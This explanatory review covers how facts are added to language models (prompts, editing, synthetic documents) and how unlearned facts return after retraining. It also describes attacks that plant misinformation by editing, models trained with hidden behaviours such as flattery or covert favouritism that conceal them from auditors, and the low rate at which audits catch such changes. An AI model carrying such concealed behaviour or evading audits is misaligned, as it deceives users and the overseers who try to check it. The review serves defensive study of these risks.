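A model can start giving wrong answers because it has forgotten facts, but researchers have also suspected that learning new facts makes a model more likely to make up false ones. Huang and colleagues trace this concern to work from 2024, including a paper by Gekhman and colleagues that found models tend to give more false answers after learning new facts in fine-tuning.

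In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed that false links, such as the one from France to Java, come from the same mechanism as useful conclusions. If they are right, suppressing the mechanism would also stop the model from drawing useful conclusions. A developer would instead have to look for accidental patterns in the new facts, such as employee profiles in which everybody from one office happens to have the same qualification.

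In the same year, Sun and colleagues found that "vermilion" spread to a model's answers about sand and skin. This is a second way a model can come to invent answers, and the remedies they tested for it may not help against the first.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, report another side effect. They asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and calculated how well each model separated the two:

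$$\text{separation} = \text{average } P(\text{“real”}) \text{ for real things} - \text{average } P(\text{“real”}) \text{ for fictional things}$$

The test used 24 real things, along with well-known fictional ones such as Hogwarts and newly invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. A model scores 1 if it always tells the real from the fictional, and 0 if it cannot tell them apart. Models that had learned a single false fact from thousands of machine-written documents lost much of this ability, while their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

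The false documents may have taught these models that unfamiliar names in confident prose are usually real. That would matter for private people, whose names are unfamiliar to most models. But the experiment used false facts, and adding true ones may not do the same damage.

### Facts in the prompt

A fact that appears only in the prompt does not change the weights, so later training has no stored pair to redirect. The fact disappears when the conversation ends, and a developer can correct it by editing the prompt.

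Wu and colleagues compared their method with prompts that state the fact just before the question, as in "Angela Becker's mother is Lisa Medina. Who is Angela Becker's mother?" They report that their trained model did better than the prompts, and also better distinguished real questions from small talk. It is surprising that a model would do badly when the prompt contains the answer, but they used a small base model that was not trained to follow instructions. On reversed questions, the prompts did far better.

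Models also treat facts in the prompt differently. Sutradhar and Roger found that when an ordinary Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its instructions, it almost always named the instructions as the source. They wanted a model that would act on the fact as if it were its own knowledge, to help researchers test how models behave in staged situations. For someone adding knowledge to a public chatbot, naming the source is an advantage because it gives the user a reason to check the fact.

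The researchers then trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, always putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. They measured the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning where it came from. For new facts and simple questions, this share rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. A short training run can therefore change how a model uses any fact in its prompt, including facts written after the training.

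This limits the protection gained by putting facts in the prompt instead of the weights. If someone has trained a model to answer questions about abuse by naming a relative, the model might also name a relative it has only read about in the prompt. Nobody has tested this, but keeping family records out of the weights would not obviously prevent it.

### Training on synthetic documents

Synthetic-document training is the most thorough way of adding a fact. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that present the fact as true, and the developer fine-tunes another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly.

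One study added 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of the distance. The study measured "belief depth", or how far a model behaves as if the added fact were ordinary knowledge.

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model about the temperature and also had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting the model and training it on synthetic documents both led it to use the false temperature in such tasks, while editing its weights directly mostly failed to do so.

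Only the documents produced facts that held up under challenge. The model usually kept its answer when it was told that its recent training had included something false, and when it debated another model for four rounds. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens did not reliably change the model's answer either. The absurd facts held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity would use it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text.

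The method needs far more text than rote memorisation. The main runs used 40,000 documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens, plus the same number of ordinary web pages. Wu and colleagues' standard run used about 211 tokens per fact, roughly 95,000 times fewer. The tasks were different, though, because each of Slocum and colleagues' 24 facts was a detailed story that the model had reason to reject. A false fact usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Slocum and colleagues still estimate that writing the documents cost only $16 to $80 per story.

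Researchers tested whether a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state that an implanted fact was false. They added 20 false and 20 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B and trained the classifier to separate true statements from false ones in general. It caught most of the false facts, but missed all five about events after the model's original training and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

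The classifier may also miss false claims about private people. A model usually has no information that contradicts an accusation against a private person, so the accusation may resemble the plausible facts that the classifier missed. This is an inference, since none of the 24 facts was chosen to test it.

Training on synthetic documents can also make a model bring up a fact too often. Without precautions, the models mentioned it in answers to only distantly related questions. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in ordinary web text and by starting each document with a fixed marker, so that the model learned to associate mentioning the fact constantly with the marker.

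Nobody seems to have tried to redirect a fact added in this way. It might be easy, because the model can already use the fact in many contexts, but it might be harder because thousands of varied documents would probably connect each person with many names. The table shows what the evidence supports for each method.

| Method | How well the model uses the fact | Exposure to a new relation |
|---|---|---|
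| Symbol, then questions | Well in new wordings, poorly in reverse | One new question can reach many facts; no test with harmful relations |
| One ordinary sentence, repeated | Poorly in new wordings | The harmful relation spread in the only experiment |
| Direct editing | Well when asked directly, poorly in related tasks | The new answer often appears under other relations without more training |
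| Synthetic documents | Well, even in distantly related tasks | No test; the fact can surface where it is not wanted |
| Prompt | Well, but gives way under challenge | Nothing stored, though training can change how the model uses the prompt |

The prompt looks like the safest place for a fact about a named person, since facts are easiest to correct there. Putting facts in the weights makes more sense for general knowledge that the model has to combine with other things it has learned.

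### Is direct editing a serious threat?

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Canyu Chen and colleagues (2024) treated editing itself as a means of attack, using it to insert misinformation and biased statements into models. They found that false common-sense claims were especially easy to insert, and that inserting one biased sentence could make answers on unrelated topics more biased. The models' general knowledge and reasoning changed so little that a user would probably not notice.

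Youssef and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, that model-editing methods are cheap, effective and available to anyone. They add that people can upload altered models to public websites, where others download them without any check on what has changed.

Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune it, and anyone who runs a chatbot can put false claims in its hidden instructions. Editing therefore adds to the danger only if it does something these simpler methods cannot.

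Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that editing usually does less. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a false story without the rest, and using more edits for each claim did not consistently help. Edits also tend to affect answers to other questions about the same subject, as with the Eiffel Tower's colour, so they are easier to notice than you would expect from measures of general knowledge.

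However, a shallow edit is enough if an attacker only wants a chatbot to name the wrong person in reply to one question, and it takes much less preparation than 40,000 documents. The point about public websites is also sound, but it applies equally to fine-tuned models, so it is a reason to check altered models whatever the method. Editing is a poor fit for what Wu and colleagues did, because redirection changes how a model uses many facts and each edit changes only one.

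### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data for harmful content. Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, but may be able to compare the model with the one it was fine-tuned from.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five positions *j* in the text, they averaged the difference between the two models' internal states *h*:

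$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j} \right), \qquad N = 10{,}000$$

Converting these averages into words produced terms from the training topic, which suggests that the fine-tuning affected more than that topic. Adding the averages back into the model while it wrote also moved its writing toward the topic. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on the false baking facts began writing about cake.

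They then gave these clues to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, had been fine-tuned on. With the clues and five questions per model, GPT-5 identified the broad topic for 91% of the models and gave a detailed description for 30%. Without the clues, those figures fell to 39% and 1%, even with 50 questions per model.

Training on accusations is narrow in the same sense, so it might well leave a trace. But most of the 33 models were trained on tens of thousands of documents, and 50 short questions per relation may leave a fainter trace. The method also works much less well when the training data are varied, and ordinary chatbot training left little or no trace. Identifying the "broad topic" is also a low standard, since naming cake-baking was enough for the model with the false temperature.

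*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also notes that the tests left out models whose behaviour changes only in response to particular inputs. An accusation that appears only when somebody asks about abuse is a somewhat similar case. There may also be false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that some methods of comparing models can mistake a feature that fine-tuning has merely shifted for one it has added.

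### How well audits work

Detection rates also depend on how the test models were trained. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven kinds of training. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The results of four methods of reading the models' internal states still varied widely with the kind of training. The quirks were often hardest to find when they came from changes to a model's normal training data, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident.

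In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it. An auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong.

The agent included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the suspect model. The best additional tool, which had another model write many text openings for it to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

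These figures are generous because the agent had ten guesses. Every model had something to find, so the figures do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better.

Other results from 2026 vary just as much with the task:

- *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an agent that had the training data and could question the model before and after fine-tuning. It flagged 56.2% of audits of eight harmful fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on five harmless ones.
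- The same paper cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect and run 114 models with a few edited neurons. They flagged 73% and 56% of them. The paper also describes a small earlier pilot, in which a model that judged one set of weights at a time caught 2 of 17 altered models and wrongly flagged none of 21 clean ones.
- In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra knew that one of the networks was poisoned and had to say which. It was right in all 10 runs when the poisoning took place during the original training, but in only 7 when it came from later fine-tuning. If there were two networks to choose from, guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.
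- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on seven out of seven models. They came from a set of 13, and the other six had dropped out because they did not show their hidden behaviour clearly enough.

None of these audits looked for a memorised fact under a new relation. They suggest that an auditor who doesn't know what to look for will often miss a hidden change, even with access to the weights. Someone who knows which facts a model has stored can ask much more specific questions.

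### A four-way check

Suppose a developer has taught a model 100 invented family ties, and a customer has fine-tuned it further. The developer suspects that the customer's training included accusations against half of the families and wants to know whether the model now accuses the other half too. Asking the model only who people's mothers are would not reveal this, because a redirected model can still answer those questions correctly.

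The developer could instead ask about each of the 50 held-out pairs in four ways. For Gene Finley, whose mother is Cody Ross, the prompts might be:

- the original relation: who is Gene Finley's mother?
- a harmless relation that also calls for a person's name: who taught Gene Finley to swim?
- the harmful relation: whom is Gene Finley abusing?
- an unrelated prompt: small talk about the weather that ends with Gene Finley's name

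The score is the share of outputs that contain the memorised name. The figures below are invented, and the rows after the first show four possible results of the customer's training.

| Model | Mother | Swimming teacher | Abuse | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's training | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Result A | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Result B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
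| Result C | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Result D | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Result A would mean that the training had linked the memorised names specifically to abuse. In result B, the model gives the memorised name to any question whose answer should be a person, so the accusation is one of many false answers. In result C, the model writes the memorised name almost every time it sees Gene Finley's name. Result D shows no sign of redirection.

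A, B and C would be equally harmful to somebody who asked about abuse, but they have different causes. A harmless fine-tune on pairs of names might produce B or C, so neither would be good evidence that the customer had trained the model on accusations. To separate A from the others, the developer can subtract the change on the harmless question from the change on the harmful one:

$$D = (\text{harmful}_{\text{after}} - \text{harmful}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{harmless}_{\text{after}} - \text{harmless}_{\text{before}})$$

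For result A, *D* is (0.86 − 0.30) − (0.32 − 0.30) = 0.54. For result B, it is 0.56 − 0.54 = 0.02. With 50 pairs and one question of each kind per pair, chance alone could easily produce a *D* of 0.1 or 0.2, so only values above about 0.25 would be convincing. Asking about more pairs would let the developer detect smaller effects.

Real results would probably be less clear-cut. In the harmless runs by Wu and colleagues, for example, the small-talk score ended up between B and C. The developer should also use several harmless questions, in case the customer had a good reason to train the model on one of them.

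Choosing the harmful question is harder. The customer's training might concern theft, blackmail or something the developer never thinks of, and a model that passes the check for abuse could fail it for fraud. Comparing internal states could help, because even a trace that reveals only the broad topic of the training would suggest which accusations to test.

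## What does this mean for methods that remove knowledge?

A developer who finds that a customer has redirected stored family ties could try to remove them from the model, but the experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests this may be difficult. Their model learned to answer a new question from half of the memorised pairs and then answered it for the other half, because the names were already in its weights. If a removal method only stops the model from producing certain facts and leaves them in the weights, retraining on a few of them could bring back the rest.

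### How unlearning methods work

The surest way to remove a fact is to train the model again from the start without it, but this is far too expensive to do for every request. Unlearning methods try to get a similar result by adjusting the existing model. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, divide them into four families:

- Some methods lower the probability of the unwanted answers. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the penalty on those answers rises. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version whose push fades once an answer has become unlikely.
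- Localised methods look for the weights that matter most to the unwanted knowledge, then edit only those or set them to zero.
- Influence-based methods estimate how the unwanted data changed the model and reverse that effect.
- Representation misdirection scrambles the model's internal state when it reads about the removed subject. The best-known version is RMU.

Many methods also train on material that the model should keep. Gradient difference, for example, combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on the rest:

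$$\text{loss} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The two terms on the right are the usual penalties on the text to forget and the text to keep, and α is the weight on the second.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, from unlearning a whole subject or ability. Removing a fact about one family relationship is untraining. Much of the research concerns two whole subjects, hazardous biology and computer security, so its results may not apply exactly to removing a single fact.

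They also compared 12 methods and found that methods with similar scores for forgetting can make very different changes inside the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, by about 10,000 on the removed material and by about 100 on harmless material from the same field. It did not affect perplexity on ordinary text from Wikipedia.

### Retraining on some of the removed facts

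Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a method has truly removed this fact, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked if the year had been 1949. In symbols,

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *Y* is the correct answer, θ is the original set of weights and *U* is the unlearning method. The mutual information *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so a value of 0 means that the new weights contain no clue to the answer.

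Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a held-out recovery test. They choose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so if it scores above chance, the unlearning must have left some of that knowledge in the model.

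The test mainly used Llama 3 8B, with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and one that trains the model on wrong answers. Three sets of facts came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from separate subjects, and hazardous knowledge without overlapping questions. Each retraining set had 628 facts and each test set 157. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed by suppressing a single format.

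The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the removed years.

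The recovery rate makes the methods look slightly worse than they are, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original model's lead over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still be recovered.

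The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one dataset learned through fine-tuning. If they are right, a developer might be able to remove the facts about invented families that Wu and colleagues added. Removing those facts would be poor evidence that the same method works on facts about real families learned in pretraining.

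A low recovery rate does not prove removal either, because if a method hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. To test this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide particular birthdays while still giving others. They used only the first half of its layers to store the birthdays and only the second half to hide them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore expose fairly selective hiding, at least when the researchers have arranged the hiding themselves.

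### Harmless text that brings knowledge back

Retraining can restore removed knowledge even when the training data includes none of the removed facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used gradient ascent to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then trained the model on general, public information about related subjects. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after the harmless retraining, which was close to the original model's score.

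Some of this rise may have little to do with hazardous knowledge. The unlearned model wrote barely readable text, and a rater will prefer a fluent answer to gibberish even if the fluent one is wrong. A multiple-choice test on independent facts, like the one Deeb and Roger used, gives better evidence.

Hu and colleagues also recovered specific names that a model could hardly guess. One model had unlearned the works of an invented author. After training on questions and answers that mentioned only one of his books, it named another, *Le Petit Sultan*. More than 70% of such attempts succeeded after light unlearning, but the rate fell with heavier unlearning.

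In another experiment, which was close to rote memorisation, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on lists of common first names in which "Mark" repeatedly came right after "Anthony". Once the model had memorised the lists, they applied unlearning until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on the beginnings of the lists, cut off after "Anthony", and checked how often it wrote "Anthony Mark" again.

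| Length of retraining | Pair appeared once in the original data | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| Medium | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| Long | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The retraining text never included "Mark", so the link between the two names had evidently survived the unlearning. The link was stronger for pairs that had appeared more often in training. On this evidence, Gene Finley and Cody Ross, who appeared in training up to 20 times in identical form, would be easy to recover, but a family relationship that appeared only once in pretraining might not return at all.

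### Is it the topic or the form of the sentence?

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that when harmless text is used to restore removed knowledge, sharing a topic with that knowledge matters less than researchers first assumed. A 2025 benchmark called BLUR had supported the assumption by comparing closely related, loosely related and unrelated text, but the three sets differed in size, so the models received different amounts of training. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every model the same number of training steps and counted its best score, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For removed knowledge of Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

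Yoon and colleagues suggest that the form of the sentences matters more. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, which had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. In the test, the model had to give an author's full name from a place and date of birth. They retrained one group of models on other facts about the same ten authors, and another on the names of different authors, using questions worded almost the same as those in the test.

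Retraining on similar questions about different authors brought back far more names than retraining on the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on the same authors recovered nothing, while the similar questions restored names within a few steps.

To explain this, they split each answer into its standard phrasing, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. They then compared the average penalties on the two parts:

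$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{phrasing}}}{L_{\text{name}}}$$

The ratio rose during unlearning, which means the model was losing the phrasing faster than the name. Retraining on any answers with the same phrasing then restored the phrasing, and the name came back with it.

The direction of the questions may also explain the gap. The questions about the same authors usually gave the name and asked for something else, such as the place of birth, while the test gave the place and asked for the name. Since models store the two directions of a fact largely separately, training in one direction may not help with the other. The questions about other authors matched the test in both form and direction. Retraining on other authors' names in very different wordings would help separate the effects of form and direction.

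On either reading, a company could accidentally undo a removal. If a developer had removed from a model the fact of who Gene Finley's mother is, a company that fine-tuned the model on thousands of questions about other people's mothers might restore it. Filtering the fine-tuning data for Gene Finley's name would not flag any of those questions.

Yoon and colleagues propose a simple defence in which GPT-4o paraphrases the questions before unlearning. Because the phrasing varies, the model can't meet the training objective by forgetting one standard sentence, so it has to forget the name. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, no names returned during retraining. The model also kept more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. Its answers about the 190 remaining authors scored 0.41 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning.

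The improvement is large, but 0.41 is still a poor score for knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. The retraining in this test also used only the original phrasing, so someone who varied the retraining questions as well might recover more.

The defence fits well with what Wu and colleagues found when adding facts, where a second wording helped far more than additional facts did. Varied wording seems to affect the fact itself, whether the aim is to add or remove it.

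### How far the recovery spreads

Fine-tuning a model on one removed subject can restore its knowledge of another. Dang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on biology restores knowledge of computer security, and vice versa. This makes sense if a single change to the model was suppressing both subjects, so that weakening it for one also weakened it for the other.

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, found that training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid two existing unlearning methods, one of them RMU. Both models returned to their original scores on hazardous biology. Their own method held up better against training on Wikipedia text, but not against training on harmless papers on virology and biology.

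Removed knowledge can also return quickly. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), gradient ascent cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.8% to 38.9%, but 25 steps of further training on that subject raised it to 61.0%. The paper proposes a more selective method, which resulted in 58.4% accuracy after 100 steps, and describes this as "substantially suppressed". However, guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so a model at 58.4% has about 84% of the original model's lead over guessing.

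How quickly a model recovers removed knowledge can be misleading on its own. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) reports that a small edited test model recovered a secret sentence after one training step. This is weak evidence that the secret was still there, because that step trained the model on the secret itself and a model without the edit took only two steps. Background text did not bring the secret back.

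Unlearning sometimes holds up fairly well. Li and colleagues recovered far fewer personal records when a model had first unlearned them with NPO.

### Comparing with a model that never knew

A fair test compares the unlearned model with a second model trained in the same way but without the removed facts. Both models then receive the same further training. If only the unlearned model starts giving the answers, the facts must still have been in its weights. If both improve equally, the further training taught them the answers.

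The comparison also shows that, after successful removal, a model should answer as if it had never learned the fact. McKinney and colleagues asked several models what genre Hina Ameen, an invented author of geology books, writes in. A model that had never read about her answered "horror", which is wrong but plausible. The model unlearned with their own method repeated fragments of her name. This keeps the fact private, but it also lets the user see that somebody has removed information about her.

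*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) includes such a reference model in its tests on invented authors. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B. A higher extraction score means the model can reproduce more of the removed text, and the last column measures how well the model still does on everything else.

| Model | Extraction score after removal | Rise after training on kept facts | Rise after training on kept and removed facts | Remaining usefulness |
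|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 0.064 | −0.001 | 0.007 | 0.596 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.198 | 0.315 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.134 | 0.318 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.089 | 0.205 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.307 | 0.637 | 0.561 |
| Pruning method by Chen and colleagues | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.049 | 0.384 |

Before further training, RMU looked like one of the better methods, with a low extraction score and little loss of usefulness. Further training raised its score by 0.637 but hardly changed the reference model, even when the training data included the removed facts. Nearly all of the removed text must therefore have survived in the RMU model.

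Chen and colleagues also looked for a measurement that could predict recovery without retraining the model. Earlier work had proposed the distance between the original and the unlearned weights, on the theory that larger changes are harder to reverse. Chen and colleagues argue that which weights changed matters more than how far they moved. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight. A removal that alters weights used mainly for the unwanted facts should therefore survive training on anything else.

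Their measure compares the squared weight changes *D* with two maps of the network. *F* is high where weights matter more to the facts being removed, and *R* where they matter more to the facts being kept:

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

Across 30 models, a higher score went with less recovery, with a correlation of −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. When Chen and colleagues left out the models made with their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance.

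The score is less helpful for choosing among the common methods. Gradient difference, NPO and RMU all score close to zero, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks such methods only coarsely. The pruning method built on the same idea is the most resistant to recovery in the table, but it reduced the model's usefulness by about a third. A milder version preserved more usefulness (0.494) but allowed about twice as much recovery.

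Rupa and Andy tried to find leftover memories by looking inside the model. They trained a simple classifier to tell memorised passages from similar ones that the model had not memorised, then tested it on new passages. In a small test model, five published unlearning methods stopped the model from reciting the memorised passages but left the classifier's accuracy at 100%.

The classifier detects a sign that the model has memorised a passage, not the passage itself. When Rupa and Andy removed the pattern that the classifier relied on, the model could still recite almost as well. The pattern may therefore remain after the model can no longer recite the passage, so finding it does not show that anyone could recover the text.

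### Removed facts that a model can work out

A model can also output a removed fact because other facts imply it. Suppose a developer removes the fact that Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross, but the model still stores the fact that Gene has a full brother whose mother is Cody Ross. A model trained without the removed fact could also infer it, so the removal succeeds if the standard is to match such a model. But it does little for Cody Ross, who asked for the removal, because the model can still reveal the fact.

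Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, measured this in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and relations as lists of numbers and rank possible facts by how likely they are. These systems are much simpler than language models but store the same kind of facts. After the researchers deleted some facts and continued training on others, even the model that had never seen the deleted facts began to rank them higher, because the remaining facts were evidence for them.

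They therefore count only the recovery beyond what this reference model shows:

$$\text{leakage} = \text{rise in the unlearned model} - \text{rise in the reference model}$$

Two recent unlearning methods leaked on every graph and every type of model tested. In one case, a method lowered the deleted facts almost to the reference model's level, but they then rose by about as much as the method had lowered them, even after subtracting the reference model's own rise.

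Deleted facts returned because of the numbers that represent the people and places. To forget a fact about a person, a method shifts that person's numbers, which also makes the model less accurate on true facts about the person. Later training shifts the numbers back to repair the true facts, and this restores the deleted fact. Fazel and colleagues designed a method that accounts for this repair, which reduced leakage by 46% to 82% compared with the best existing method for such graphs.

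Language models don't keep a separate list of numbers for each person, so the mechanism may not apply to them directly, but a removed fact can still be deduced from others they hold. Ruihan Wu and colleagues tested this with invented family relations in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024). They counted a fact as removed only if it no longer followed from the facts the model still held. The methods they tried either left enough facts to deduce the target or removed many unrelated ones.

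Models often fail to combine two newly learned facts when they have to answer immediately, but writing out their reasoning helps, and newer models are much better at combining facts from pretraining. As models improve, they are therefore likely to get better at deducing removed knowledge from related facts that remain, which would make removal harder. They may be able to recover general knowledge even without those related facts. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests this by having a model unlearn a well-known algorithm and then try to reinvent it, with or without hints.

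The model can make an accusation without deducing anything, because the removed name may still be its most likely answer to other questions about Gene Finley. If unlearning mainly disrupts the model's response to the wording "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", as the results from Yoon and colleagues suggest, the link between the two names could remain. The model would then appear to have forgotten the mother but could still name her when asked whom Gene is abusing.

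This would be easy to test with the invented families. Researchers could have a model memorise 100 pairs, unlearn all of them as answers to the question about mothers, and then train it on accusations involving 50 of them. If it names the right people for the other 50, and a model that never memorised the pairs does not, the unlearning has suppressed the answers about mothers but not removed the pairs from the model. Researchers should also ask the question in reverse, because a model that no longer names Cody Ross as Gene Finley's mother may still name Gene Finley as Cody Ross's child.

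### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

If removal is unreliable, a developer can instead filter out the unwanted material before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without text relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods applied after pretraining. They did no worse on unrelated tasks, but could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

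The reference model in the table by Chen and colleagues is a small-scale example of filtering, and the missing knowledge was hardest to bring back in that model. The main drawback is that filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer who discovers a problem later would have to start again, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical. Filtering also suits subjects better than individual facts. A developer can identify most papers on dangerous viruses but can't list in advance every family tie that might support an accusation, and most such facts are harmless and useful.

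In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability in one model, then distilled that model by training a fresh one to imitate its outputs. The fresh model learned the first model's behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in its weights. A variant that uses less compute starts from the unlearned model with its weights partly randomised, rather than from a fresh model. At its strongest setting, on small language and arithmetic tasks, this variant produced models that resisted retraining as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the compute.

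That is still a large part of the cost of training a model, so a company could not do it for every deletion request. The fresh start appears to be essential. When Rupa and Andy trained a model that had memorised a sentence to imitate one that had not, it stopped reciting the sentence, but their classifier could still detect the memory with 92% accuracy.

### Removing the knowledge again

A provider that keeps control of the weights has a much cheaper option, which is to repeat the removal after each round of fine-tuning. McKinney and colleagues store the change that the unlearning made to the weights and add it to the customer's version of the model:

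$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

The stored change comes from their unlearning method, K-FADE. It looks for the change that makes the unwanted text much less likely while altering the model's other outputs as little as possible:

$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + \eta \, G^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{forget}}$$

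The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{forget}}$ is the direction that raises the penalty on the unwanted text fastest, and η sets the step size. The matrix *G* measures how strongly each change in the weights would affect the model's answers on material it should keep. Dividing by *G* in effect steers the step away from the changes that would most damage those answers. To remove hazardous knowledge, McKinney and colleagues took eight such steps, recalculating *G* each time.

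On Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 64.3% to 30.1%, not far above guessing, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 58.4% to 57.2%. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on related text, the model regained nearly all of the hazardous knowledge. Adding the stored change lowered the accuracy again, even in a model fine-tuned on the removed material itself. Adding the stored changes from RMU and another existing method worked less well.

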